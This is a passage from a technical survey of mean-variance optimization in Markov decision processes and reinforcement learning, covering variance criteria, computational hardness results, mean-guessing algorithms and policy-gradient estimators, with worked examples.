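Per-step variance is the same in the last four rows because it depends only on how often each reward occurs, not on the order of the rewards or whether they were predictable.

### Who cares about each variance

Total-reward variance suits someone who looks only at the final result, such as a traveller who wants to know when they will arrive. In *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) accept it for long-term investments that an investor judges at the end of the year. They argue that it is wrong for a bank that checks its profit and loss every day, because large daily gains and losses can cancel out over the year.

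*A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes* (Ma, Ma and Xia, 2022) makes a similar case with self-driving cars, which have to be safe at every point along the road. This example is weaker than it looks, because a car that drives equally badly at every moment has no per-step variance.

The criterion that uses a separate average for each step suits someone who works to a budget. A farmer who earns nothing until the harvest and then receives a fixed sum has a very uneven income but no uncertainty. Cacciamani and colleagues argue that such a schedule is not risky in a financial sense, however the payments are spread over time.

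### Sobel's recursion

In 1982 Matthew Sobel derived a formula for computing the variance of total reward one step at a time. For a fixed policy, V(s) is the mean total reward from state s, and σ²(s) is its variance. From s, the agent receives a reward R, moves to a next state S′, and collects a total G′ from there. Its total from s is therefore R + γG′.

Given R and S′, the mean of this total is R + γV(S′). Its variance is γ²σ²(S′), because R is now a constant and variance scales with the square of γ. The law of total variance then gives

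σ²(s) = Var(R + γV(S′)) + γ²E[σ²(S′)].

Suppose an agent earns 0 or 10 with equal probability at every step, forever, and γ is 0.9. The variance of one reward is 25. Since V is the same everywhere, σ² = 25 + 0.81σ², so σ² is about 132.

The formula assumes that γ shrinks later rewards. Some modellers instead read γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. Both readings give the same mean, but *An inequality for variances of the discounted rewards* (2009) proves that the variance is smaller when γ shrinks the rewards. For example, an agent that earns 1 at every step with γ = 0.9 always has a discounted total of 10, so the variance is 0. If each step instead has a 10% chance of being the last, the mean total is still 10 but the variance is 90.

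### Why the recursion is not enough for dynamic programming

Dynamic programming requires monotonicity, which means that if one way of continuing is better from every next state, it must also be better for the plan as a whole. Sobel's recursion lacks this property because changing the continuation changes V as well as the later variance.

Suppose a fair coin pays 0 or 1. After a 1, the run ends. After a 0, the agent can take nothing or accept a gamble that pays 0.9 or 1.1 with equal odds. An agent that works backwards to minimise variance takes nothing, because that has a variance of 0 and the gamble has a variance of 0.01. Its total is then 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25. If it had accepted the gamble, every total would have been between 0.9 and 1.1, with a variance of 0.005. The gamble adds a little variance after a 0, but it makes the average total the same for both results of the toss.

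Prashanth and Fu (2018) point out in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that the lack of monotonicity rules out policy iteration, a standard method that repeatedly evaluates a policy and then switches to better actions. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* shows that policy iteration works again if all the policies being compared have the same mean total reward from every state. V is then fixed, and the variance behaves like an ordinary expected cost with discount factor γ². This condition is strict, and the coin example doesn't meet it because the gamble has a mean of 1 and the alternative has a mean of 0.

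The average squared total, E[G²], also has a recursion, and subtracting V² from E[G²] gives the variance. *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) estimates the variance of a given policy this way. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (2024) notes that this recursion is monotone, unlike Sobel's. The recursion helps with evaluating a policy but much less with choosing one, because the policy with the lowest E[G²] keeps totals close to zero rather than their mean.

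### The steady-state criterion

A process that runs forever without discounting has no final total, so its designer needs another way to measure variability. In *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* (1989), Jerzy Filar, Lodewijk Kallenberg and Huey-Miin Lee proposed penalizing variability in the stream of rewards. For a long-running process, the penalty applies to the steady-state variance, which is the average squared distance between individual rewards and their long-run average.

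Prashanth and Fu use two streams to explain the motive for measuring steady-state variance. One stream is always 0, and the other alternates between 100 and −100. Both have a long-run average of 0, and that average has no variance, but the steady-state variance is 0 for the constant stream and 10,000 for the alternating one.

The criterion also has convenient mathematics. The steady-state variance equals the average squared reward minus the square of the average reward, so the score is

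average of (R − λR²) + λ(average of R)².

Both averages depend only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. The score is a convex (upward-curving) function of these frequencies, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible frequencies. Each corner corresponds to a policy that never chooses at random. Ma and colleagues credit Filar, Kallenberg and Lee with proving that such a policy is always among the best.

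Dynamic programming still does not apply directly. The penalty on today's reward depends on how far that reward is from an average that later actions help determine, as *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance* (2020) explains. If the designer guesses the average and holds it fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary one that dynamic programming can solve, much like the portfolio problem with a fixed target b.

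Variability over time can also be measured in more than one way. *Variability Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* defines two measures that generally disagree. For example, a process can settle permanently at 0 in some runs and at 10 in others, so that its rewards are steady within each run but vary widely between runs. Researchers don't always justify their choice of measure. Prashanth and Fu use total-reward variance for discounted problems and steady-state variance for long-run averages, and explicitly set aside the question of which is more appropriate. Steady-state variance remains in use, for example in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

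### Reward volatility and its bound

Bisi and colleagues extended per-step variance to discounted problems and called it "reward volatility". They give the reward at step t the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. These weights add up to 1, so they define an average reward J = (1 − γ)E[G]. Reward volatility is the weighted average of (R − J)² over all steps and runs, and the objective is J minus λ times this volatility.

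Besides capturing interim swings, reward volatility is easier to handle mathematically than total-reward variance, because it leaves out the correlations between rewards at different steps. They also proved that it limits total-reward variance:

Var(total reward) ≤ Var(single reward)/(1 − γ)².

In any run, (1 − γ)G is the weighted average of the rewards, so (1 − γ)G − J is the weighted average of their differences from J. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Averaging over runs therefore shows that (1 − γ)²Var(G) is at most the reward volatility.

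An agent that keeps reward volatility low therefore also bounds its total-reward variance, but the bound can be very loose. If the rewards are independent and all have the same mean and variance, the bound is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the true variance, which is 19 times at γ = 0.9 and 199 times at γ = 0.99. The bound equals the true variance only when every reward within a run is the same, so that rewards can vary only between runs.

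In one simulated investment problem, Bisi and colleagues found that minimising reward volatility gave almost the same trade-off between mean and total-reward variance as minimising total-reward variance directly. The bound doesn't guarantee this elsewhere, because a policy can have high reward volatility but no total-reward variance. In a process without randomness, for example, the total reward is always the same, but reward volatility is positive unless all the rewards are equal.

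Bisi and colleagues see this difference as an advantage. They describe two policies without randomness whose rewards alternate between gains and losses. One policy has swings ten times as large as the other's and a very slightly higher total. Since neither total varies, the mean-variance objective ranks the policy with larger swings higher at every λ. This is a defect for a bank that could run out of cash after a large interim loss. For someone who can wait for the total, the larger swings do no harm, and avoiding them would slightly reduce the total.

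### What a larger prize does in the maze

Luo and colleagues' maze shows how per-step variance can mislead an agent. The safe path has ten steps that each lose the agent one point, then a reward at the goal. Nothing on this path is random, so the variance of its total reward is zero regardless of the size of the goal reward.

If the goal reward is 10, the eleven rewards average 0 and their variance is 10. Raising the goal reward to 20 increases the average to 0.91 and the variance to about 36.4. Doubling the goal reward therefore lowers the safe path's per-step score at any λ above 0.034.

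Luo and colleagues tested this with the method from *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which penalises per-step variance by changing the rewards. The method found the safe path when the goal reward was 20 but failed when it was 40. With λ = 0.2 and an untrained agent, it turns a goal reward of 20 into about −61 and one of 40 into about −282. Wandering until the time limit loses about 95 points, so reaching the goal is still better than wandering when the original reward is 20, but worse when it is 40.

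The problem comes partly from the method, which starts from the average reward of an untrained agent, so almost any success counts as a large deviation. But a better starting point wouldn't remove it, because the per-step variance of the safe path rises with the prize.

### A separate target for each step

In 2026, Cacciamani and colleagues proposed penalising only each reward's deviation from a target specific to its time step. With a squared penalty, the best target is the average reward at that step among the runs still going. Their measure, inhomogeneous reward volatility, is the discounted sum of the squared deviations.

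A small example shows how using separate targets differs from the alternatives. An agent chooses a number a and receives a first reward with mean a and standard deviation |a|. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the total is always 1. Total-reward variance is therefore zero for every a and does not favor any choice. Per-step variance is lowest at a = 1/4, a compromise between making the first reward certain and making the two rewards equal on average. With a separate target for each reward, the best choice is a = 0, which gives rewards of 0 and then 1 with certainty.

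Cacciamani and colleagues prove two inequalities. The new measure is never larger than reward volatility, if both are discounted sums, because the average squared distance from a step's own mean is never larger than that from any other number. If the number of steps is fixed, it also limits total-reward variance:

Var(total reward) ≤ Γ × inhomogeneous reward volatility,

where Γ is the sum of the discount weights, or 1/(1 − γ) for an endless process. Together, the two inequalities make this bound at least as tight as the one from Bisi and colleagues.

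The new measure also does better in a trading problem with a fixed horizon, where a trader has five days to sell a million shares. Selling faster lowers the price but leaves less time for the market to move. A trader who penalises per-step variance never sells everything at once, however high λ is, because that would put the whole cost into the first day. With separate targets, the plan shifts from equal daily sales towards selling everything immediately as λ rises, as expected.

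### Detours when the length is random

The bound on total-reward variance fails if the number of steps is random. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and a run lasts 10 or 20 steps with equal probability. Each reward equals its expected value at that step, so the inhomogeneous volatility is zero, but the total is −10 or −20 and has a variance of 25.

Cacciamani and colleagues found stranger effects in a grid world, where an agent moves between squares. The agent loses 1 point per step and 35 for hitting an obstacle, and gains 35 for reaching the goal. A run lasts at most 35 steps, and a random move replaces the agent's chosen move 8% of the time. At low λ, the agent takes the shortest path, through a narrow corridor between obstacles. At intermediate λ, it still takes the risky corridor, but when it could enter the goal at the fourth step, it makes two pointless moves and enters at the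 sixth.

The reason is that random moves delay some runs. About 28% of runs have at least one random move in the first four steps. If a quarter of the runs are late, they get −1 at step four while the others get 35, so the variance for that step alone is 243. An agent that always waits gets −1 at step four in every run, so its variance there is zero. By step six, almost every run can reach the goal, so a reward of 35 is more predictable.

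At high λ, the agent steers straight into an obstacle. Cacciamani and colleagues defend this because avoiding the obstacles for all 35 steps would incur about the same total penalty as hitting one immediately. The defence is fair given those rewards, but a designer who considers a crash worse than wasted time has to penalise crashes more heavily.

They also tried the monotone version of the score, which lets the agent count only part of a windfall. At some values of λ the agent took a longer, safer route to the goal, but at others it still made pointless moves. An exponential penalty removed the round trips but not all of the unnecessary steps. Cacciamani and colleagues suggest that agents that learn with neural networks may be too imprecise to find such detours, but imprecision is a poor safeguard because a better learner would find them.

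Total-reward variance gives the agent far less reason to wait. Entering the goal at step four gives a total of 32 and entering at step six gives 30, a small difference compared with the 70 points between the goal and an obstacle. Total-reward variance is therefore the better choice, although it is harder to optimise, when the task ends once the agent succeeds and the user doesn't mind exactly when the reward arrives.

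## How hard is it to compute the best mean-variance policy?

Dynamic programming can solve an ordinary MDP with thousands of states in seconds because it handles one step at a time. This method fails when the objective penalizes the variance of the total reward. The work needed to find the best policy then depends mainly on how many different values the total reward can take. A computer can keep track of them all if there are few, but with very many, the problem can be as hard as other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

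### What the agent needs to know

In an ordinary MDP, an agent that knows only the current state and the time can do as well as one that remembers everything. Mannor and Tsitsiklis found that when the agent instead wants the highest mean total reward under a ceiling on its variance, it helps to know the accumulated reward and to randomize its choices.

In the coin example, the best policy depends on the reward accumulated so far. The agent can stop with a total of 0, or toss a coin for a reward of 0 or 1 and then choose a further reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the variance has to be zero. An agent that can't see the coin's reward has to follow the same rule after both results, so tossing always leaves some variance and the agent has to stop at 0. An agent that remembers the coin's reward can bring the total to exactly 1 every time by choosing the other value.

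To see how random choice can help, suppose action a always pays 0, action b has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the ceiling on the variance is 1/2. An agent that can't randomise has to choose a. If it instead chooses b with probability p, the mean is p and the average squared reward is 2p, so the variance is 2p − p². This is within the ceiling when p is at most 1 − √½, or about 0.29. Randomising can therefore raise the mean from 0 to about 0.29.

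An agent that is allowed to randomise needs to know only the state, the time and the accumulated reward. The rest of the history is useful only as a source of randomness for an agent that isn't. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a process that passes at random through one of two states, neither of which affects anything later. An agent that isn't allowed to randomise can get the same effect as randomising by choosing b only after the rarer state.

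Randomising helps here only because of the ceiling. At a fixed λ, choosing b with probability p scores p − λ(2p − p²), which curves upward in p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, prove more generally that some policy that never randomises achieves the best score in any process that runs until it reaches a target and has no negative rewards.

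### Why the attainable set has dents

The second moment of the total reward is the average of its square, E[G²]. If an agent chooses at random between two policies, the mean and second moment of the mixture are weighted averages of those of the two policies. On a graph of mean against second moment, the mixture therefore lies on the line segment between them. This makes the set of attainable points convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points). Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can search this set.

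A graph of mean against variance doesn't have this property, because the variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean. Suppose one action always pays 0 and another always pays 1. Both have zero variance, but choosing between them with equal odds gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. No mixture of the two reaches the point halfway between them on the graph, which has a mean of 0.5 and zero variance. Piribauer and colleagues show that the mixtures of any two policies trace a parabola on this graph.

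As a result, a ceiling on the variance and a fixed λ can lead to different policies. Suppose an agent has three policies, with means of 0, 1 and 2 and variances of 0, 0.9 and 1.6. Under a variance ceiling of 1, the policy with a mean of 1 is best. But it isn't the best policy for any λ, because it scores higher than the policy with a mean of 0 only if λ is below 1.11, and higher than the policy with a mean of 2 only if λ is above 1.43. This can't happen in Markowitz's portfolio problem, where the investor can divide money between options.

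### Splitting numbers into equal sums

The numbers 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 can be divided into two groups with the same sum, since 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4. Nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether a long list of large numbers can be split this way. The problem, which Mannor and Tsitsiklis call "subset sum", is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem would provide one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

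Mannor and Tsitsiklis turned this puzzle into an MDP. With probability 1/2, the process ends immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise it goes through one step for each number on the list, and at each step the agent chooses whether to gain or lose that number. Since half of all runs end with a total of 0, a policy has zero variance only if the other half do too, which requires the gains to equal the losses. With the five numbers above, the agent can gain 8 and 7 and lose 6, 5 and 4. A fast method for finding zero-variance policies would therefore give a fast method for splitting numbers. Five numbers allow only 32 combinations of gains and losses, but fifty allow about 10¹⁵.

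The same argument works for a fixed λ if the longer branch begins with a guaranteed reward of 1/λ. If s is the gains minus the losses, the total is either 0 or 1/λ + s, with equal odds. The score reaches its highest possible value, 1/(4λ), exactly when s is 0, so computing the best score shows whether the numbers can be split.

The problem becomes even harder if the process has no fixed number of steps. Piribauer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy reaches a given score is then EXPTIME-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time method, so this one has none either, even if P = NP.

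They also show that, under the best policy, the agent has to track its accumulated reward only up to a certain bound. Beyond that bound, it should collect as little further reward as possible, just as the lucky agent in the coin example refuses the second unit. Finding a policy is much easier if variance only breaks ties between policies with the highest mean, and Piribauer and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for that case.

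### Small numbers make the problem easier

The number puzzle is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If there are fifty whole numbers, none above 100, the accumulated reward lies between −5,000 and 5,000. A computer can easily keep a table with a row for each of these 10,001 values. With fifty 15-digit numbers, the table would need about 10¹⁷ rows.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this to build pseudopolynomial algorithms, whose running time is polynomial in the size of the largest reward rather than in its number of digits, as a polynomial algorithm would require. If rewards are integers between −K and K and there are T steps, the accumulated reward has at most 2KT + 1 possible values. Adding this total to the state gives a larger MDP, and linear programming can then determine whether any policy has a given mean and a variance below a given limit.

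Finding the lowest variance for a mean of *at least* some amount is harder because the attainable set isn't convex. Mannor and Tsitsiklis divide the possible means into narrow slices, find the lowest second moment in each slice, and subtract the square of the mean. This approximates the trade-off between mean and variance as closely as the user wants, but a smaller error requires more slices. Rewards that aren't whole numbers can be rounded first. Mannor and Tsitsiklis left open whether a pseudopolynomial algorithm could find the exact answer.

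Simpler policies can be harder to find. If the agent sees only the state and the time, and not its accumulated reward, the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

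In the corresponding MDP, the process either ends immediately with 0 or presents a random clause. The agent picks one of the clause's three variables and gains 1 if making that variable true would satisfy the clause, or loses 1 if making it false would. It then moves to that variable's state, where it chooses to gain or lose 1. The variance is zero only if the second reward always cancels the first. An agent that remembers the first reward can easily ensure this. An agent that doesn't remember it has to choose the same second reward every time it reaches a given variable's state, so it has to fix that variable as true or false for all the clauses. It therefore has to solve the logic puzzle, even though every reward is 1 or −1.

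### Which conjecture the results need

Mannor and Tsitsiklis's conclusion that no polynomial-time method exists assumes only that P ≠ NP. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the new algorithm still takes far longer than polynomial time and doesn't help with subset sum. The hardness results for mean-variance policies therefore still hold.

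P versus NP remains open. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had long considered a "warmup" for P ≠ NP, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

### Guessing the mean

Hardness results describe the worst cases, and many practical problems are much easier. Li Xia and Zhihui Yu developed a method for them in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*. It starts from a simple fact about variance. For any uncertain quantity X and any number y,

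E[(X − y)²] = Var(X) + (E[X] − y)².

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when y equals the mean. So

Var(X) = min over y of E[(X − y)²].

Putting this into the mean-variance objective shows that the best attainable score is the largest value of

E[G − λ(G − y)²]

over all policies and all numbers y. Here y acts as a guess at the mean. It plays the same part as Li and Ng's target b, which equals y + 1/(2λ), so dynamic programming works once y is fixed and the agent keeps track of its rewards.

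The agent does this by keeping an extra number in its state, starting at y and subtracting each reward it receives. The number ends at y − G, and the agent receives a final penalty of λ(y − G)².

Trying every possible y would take a long time, so Xia and Yu start with a guess and update it. They find the best policy for the current y, calculate that policy's true mean, use it as the next y, and repeat until the policy stops changing. From the second round on, the score can't fall. With y set to the old policy's mean, the new policy scores at least as high as the old one in the expression above, and changing y to the new policy's mean can't lower its score.

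### Why the method can stop too early

The coin example is small enough to solve by hand. With λ = 3 and no option to stop before the toss, accepting the further unit after a coin that paid w is better if y is above w + 1/3. The agent therefore accepts after a 0 if y is above 1/3, and after a 1 if y is above 4/3.

| Guess y | Best policy for that guess | True mean (the next y) | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
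| Below 1/3 | Never accept | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1/3 to 4/3 | Accept only after a 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 4/3 | Always accept | 1.5 | 0.75 |

If the designer starts with y = 1, the guess already equals the true mean, so the method stops with a score of 1. If the designer starts with y = 1.5, the method also stops immediately, but with a score of only 0.75. If the designer starts with y = 0, the method moves to y = 0.5 and then reaches the best policy.

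Xia and Yu prove that their method always reaches a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves the result. A small change here means following a different policy with a small probability. Suppose the agent always accepts, except that with probability δ it switches to the better policy. The score is then

0.75 − 0.5δ + 0.75δ².

It falls at first, to 0.67 at δ = 1/3, and exceeds 0.75 only when δ is above 2/3. An algorithm that takes only small improving steps can't get past this dip.

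Xia and Yu also give a condition under which the method always finds the global optimum. The next state and the reward must both be linear in the current state and action, and the allowed states and actions must form convex sets. The coin example does not meet this condition because the agent can take only 0 or 1, not values in between.

The problem disappears if the agent can take any fraction of the second unit. Starting from y = 1.5, it takes all of the unit after a 0 and two thirds after a 1. Its mean is 1.333, which becomes the next guess. The guesses after that are 1.25, 1.208 and so on, approaching 1.167. At that limit, the agent takes a third of the second unit after a 1, and its score is 1.083. Starting from y = 1 leads to the same policy.

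### Portfolio, queue and warehouse

Xia and Yu tested the method on three problems, two of which satisfy the condition for a global optimum. One of these is an example from Li and Ng in which an investor with a wealth of 1 and λ = 2 trades for four periods. Cash earns 4% per period, and three risky assets have expected returns of 16.2%, 24.6% and 22.8%. The method reached y = 10.1 from all five starting guesses, which ranged from 2 to 20.

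The paper reports a best score of 5.7761, but this can't be right. Its formula gives 1.1697 + 4.4876, or 5.66, and recalculating from the original returns and covariances without rounding gives 5.64. The excess is about the size of one constant term in the formula (0.12), so a program that added this term twice would explain it. The term doesn't depend on y or the policy, so the error doesn't affect which policy is best.

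The example is also very unrealistic as finance. The investor expects to turn 1 into 10.1 in four periods and starts by borrowing about 25 times their own wealth. The example is useful only for testing whether the method agrees with a known solution.

In the queueing problem, a server has a backlog of work. In each of four periods, the operator chooses how much work to do, up to one unit, at a cost of 2 per unit. Work left at the end of a period costs 1 per unit. New work arrives in about half the periods, in a random amount of up to one unit. At λ = 2, the expected total cost under the best policy was 16.59 for a starting backlog of 4, 20.59 for a backlog of 5 and 24.59 for a backlog of 6. Each extra unit adds exactly 4 because the server can't clear it within the four periods, so it costs 1 in each of them. The method found the global optimum from every starting guess.

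The lowest expected cost for a backlog of 4 is 15.5, so the mean-variance operator pays about 1.1 more on average for a steadier bill. The extra cost comes from deliberate waste. In the last period, for example, the operator may do a unit of work that costs 2 and saves only 1, because it brings an unusually low bill closer to the average. Few operators would want this unless someone needs the bill to be predictable.

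The third problem, managing a warehouse's stock, doesn't satisfy the condition, because orders come in whole units and stock can't fall below zero. The warehouse holds up to ten units, and the manager orders stock over ten periods. Demand in each period is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. Each unit of demand brings in 4, each unit ordered costs 2, each unit left over costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3. λ is again 2.

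| Starting stock | Mean profit | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4 | 67.4 | −80.3 |
| 5 | 67.0 | 81.5 | −95.9 |
| 10 | 74.0 | 131.7 | −189.3 |

The manager who starts with ten free units has the worst score of the three, even though the stock raises mean profit by almost 20. In this problem, profit varies less when stock is low. When there is unsold stock, one more unit of demand adds 5 to profit (4 in revenue and 1 in saved storage). When stock has run out, it adds only 1, because the shortage cost cancels most of the revenue. The policy therefore holds less stock than a profit-maximising manager would. A manager who ignored variance and started with an empty warehouse would earn about 71 on average, with a variance of around 400.

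With a starting stock of 0 to 4, the method found the global optimum from each of five initial guesses. With more stock, some guesses led to other local optima with slightly lower scores. Xia and Yu suggest that a local optimum may be good enough in practice. It was in this warehouse, but in the coin example the worse local optimum scores a quarter less than the global one.

They checked the warehouse results by trying guesses for the mean from −300 to 400 in steps of 0.1. This grid search is more reliable than they suggest. The mean of the best policy is never more than 0.05 from a point on the grid, so the search's score is at most λ × 0.05², or 0.005, below the best. All the guesses can share one table of states and remaining amounts, so a single backward pass covers the whole grid. For whole-number rewards and a fixed λ, a designer can therefore get arbitrarily close to the global optimum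 in pseudopolynomial time. The iterative method, which may stop at a local optimum, is mainly useful when this table would be too large.

### A global method for processes that don't end

Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, use the same guess y for processes that run forever, with a penalty on steady-state variance. The calculation is simpler here because the penalty depends on the gap between each reward and y, so the agent doesn't need to track its accumulated reward. Local optima still occur, but Xia and Ma found a way to rule out whole ranges of policies at once.

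Suppose the best policy for a guess y turns out to have a mean of m. Then no policy whose mean is at least as close to y as m is can have a higher score. The reason is that, for a given y, the method ranks policies by

true score − λ(mean − y)².

A policy with a mean closer to y has less deducted from its score, so it would have ranked first if its true score were also higher. The algorithm can therefore rule out every mean within |y − m| of y. It then takes the midpoint of the highest remaining interval as the next guess and repeats until no possible means are left. The best policy it has found is the global optimum.

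The same reasoning works for total reward, so the designer can use it to solve the coin example. The possible means run from 0 to 2, so the search starts at y = 1. It finds the policy with a score of 1, whose mean is exactly 1, and so crosses out only that point. The next guess, 1.5, also crosses out only itself. Guesses of 1.75, 1.25 and 0.5 then cross out everything from 1.5 to 2, from 1 to 1.5 and from 0 to 1, respectively. After these five calculations, the designer knows that no policy scores more than 1.

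A second rule speeds this up. Variance is never negative, so a policy can't score more than its mean. The algorithm can therefore cross out every mean below the best score found so far. In the coin example, this makes the guess of 0.5 unnecessary. In tests by Xia and Ma, the rule saved the most work in large problems with a moderate λ.

In the worst case, the algorithm has to solve 2N + 1 ordinary MDPs, where N is the number of policies. A warehouse with room for four units has 120 policies, so the limit is 241, but the algorithm needed only 6 in the test. With room for ten units there are 39.9 million policies, so the limit is of little use for predicting the running time, and the argument for using the algorithm depends on how quickly it finishes in experiments.

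Those experiments also show that a local optimum can score well below the global one. In the warehouse with room for four units and λ = 10, the global optimum scored −4.500, while two other local optima scored −5.376 and −6.382. Raising λ or enlarging the warehouse created more local optima, and an earlier method that could stop at one of them did comparatively worse as the warehouse grew.

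## How can an agent learn a mean-variance policy from experience?

The methods in the last section need a model of the process that gives the probability of every next state and reward. In reinforcement learning, the agent has no such model. It tries actions, observes the rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more. Policy gradient methods do this with a policy that assigns a probability to each action and has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. After one or more runs, the agent uses the results to estimate which direction to shift the parameters to improve the objective, then shifts them that way. The best mean-variance policy is no easier to find this way than with a model, so most of these methods are designed to find only a local optimum.

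### The gradient of the objective

The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes of a quantity with respect to each parameter. For a single run, let ω be the gradient of the log-probability of the actions that the agent chose. Moving the parameters along ω makes those actions more likely. A standard result, the likelihood ratio method, gives

∇E[G] = E[Gω],

where G is again the total reward. The agent therefore makes the actions of each run more likely in proportion to the run's total reward, and on average these adjustments point along the gradient of the mean. The same rule gives ∇E[G²] = E[G²ω]. Since the variance is E[G²] minus the square of E[G], the gradient of the mean-variance objective is

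E[Gω] − λE[G²ω] + 2λ E[G] E[Gω].

A single run gives estimates of the first two terms that are right on average. The last term is harder to estimate because it is a product of two averages. If the agent estimates both factors from the same run, it multiplies G by Gω and gets G²ω, whose average generally differs from the product of the two averages.

The error can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose action a always gives a reward of 0, action b gives 0 or 2 with equal odds, and the agent chooses b with probability p. The mean is p and the variance is 2p − p². At λ = 1 and p = 0.25, the true slope of the mean minus λ times the variance is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the agent should choose b less often. If it uses the same run to estimate both factors in the last term, that term averages 4 instead of 0.5. The estimated slope then averages +3, and the agent learns to choose b more often.

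### Double sampling

The direct remedy is double sampling, where the agent estimates E[G] from one set of runs and E[Gω] from an independent set. *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2018) argues that this requires a simulator that can produce two next states from the same state and action. Luo and colleagues reply that the agent only has to complete several runs before it changes its policy. They are right whenever the task can be restarted, as in a game or a robot simulation.

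Double sampling has the drawback that each run helps estimate only one of the two factors. The bias it removes also shrinks as the number of runs grows. In the example, an agent that uses the same n runs for both factors overestimates the slope by 3.5/n on average. With fifty runs the bias is 0.07, too small to change the slope's sign. The bias is therefore most serious for agents that update their policy after every run, which were the subject of most early research.

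### Learning at two speeds

*Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) derives the gradient of total-reward variance for tasks that end, and uses it in a learning algorithm. The agent updates its running estimates of the mean and variance quickly and its policy slowly, so the estimated mean stays close to the current policy's true mean. That estimate comes mostly from earlier runs, so it depends little on chance events in the current one.

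The designer sets a ceiling on the variance instead of a value of λ. The agent maximises

mean − c × (excess variance)²,

where the excess is zero if the variance is below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 50 and c = 0.1, a variance of 60 costs 10 points and a variance of 150 costs 1,000. Tamar and colleagues suggest solving the problem for a small c first, then raising c and continuing from the policy already found. They proved that the method converges to a local optimum and demonstrated it on a portfolio problem.

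Liu and colleagues object that the two speeds are hard to tune in practice. If the policy changes too fast, the stored mean is out of date, and if it changes too slowly, training takes a very long time. The proof also applies only in the limit of endless training, so a designer can't use it to work out how many runs are enough.

### Perturbed parameters and traffic signals

Discounting makes the gradient harder to estimate. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh show that the gradient's formula then involves the gradient of the mean total reward from every state, not only from the starting state. They avoid the formula by perturbing the policy and estimating the gradient from the effect.

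The agent adds a small random amount, positive or negative, to every parameter at once. It then compares the objective under the original and perturbed policies, and divides the difference by each parameter's perturbation to estimate that parameter's slope. The other parameters' perturbations are as likely to push the estimate up as down, so their effects average out over many repetitions. Estimating every slope once takes two evaluations, however many parameters there are, whereas perturbing 1,000 parameters one at a time in both directions would take 2,000.

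Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh also let the agent adjust λ. The designer chooses a variance limit, and the agent raises λ while the estimated variance is above the limit and lowers it while the estimate is below. λ changes at a third speed, slower than the policy, which changes more slowly than the estimates of mean and variance. As in portfolio choice, a limit can be easier to interpret than λ. Prashanth and Fu note that in traffic control, the limit is the amount of variation in delay that is acceptable.

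Their test also used traffic signals, in a simulated road network where the controller tried to keep down the total number of vehicles as a stand-in for delay. The versions that limited variance had a higher but steadier cost than those that ignored it. This held for both discounted cost and the long-run average. Drivers as a group therefore waited longer in exchange for steadier traffic, as the designers intended. But a steady number of vehicles doesn't guarantee that any one driver's delay is predictable, because a queue can move from one road to another without changing the total.

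### A target that the agent learns

Liu and colleagues removed the product of averages with the same identity that Xia and Yu later used to guess the mean. Their agent stores a number y, which tracks the mean plus 1/(2λ). This is the target b from Li and Ng's portfolio method. After each run, the agent moves y a little towards G + 1/(2λ). It then changes its policy as if the run had earned

2yG − G²,

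which equals y² − (G − y)². A run therefore counts most when its total is exactly y. At λ = 0.1 and a mean of 10, y is 15. A total of 15 then counts as 225, a total of 10 or 20 counts as 200, and a total of −10 counts as −400.

The agent needs only one run per update because y is a stored number, not an average it has to estimate again each time. Liu and colleagues also proved how close the method gets to a local optimum after a given number of runs. Their guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from those the agent had during training, not to the last one.

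The algorithm updates y with a run's total before using y on the same run, which brings back a little of the double-sampling error. In the example with actions a and b, a step size of 0.01 for y adds 0.07 to the estimated slope. Using the value of y from before the run would avoid the error.

### Trust regions and modified rewards

Bisi and colleagues changed the objective instead of the estimate. They penalise per-step variance, so the penalty can be part of each reward. If J is the average reward, the agent learns from

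r − λ(r − J)²

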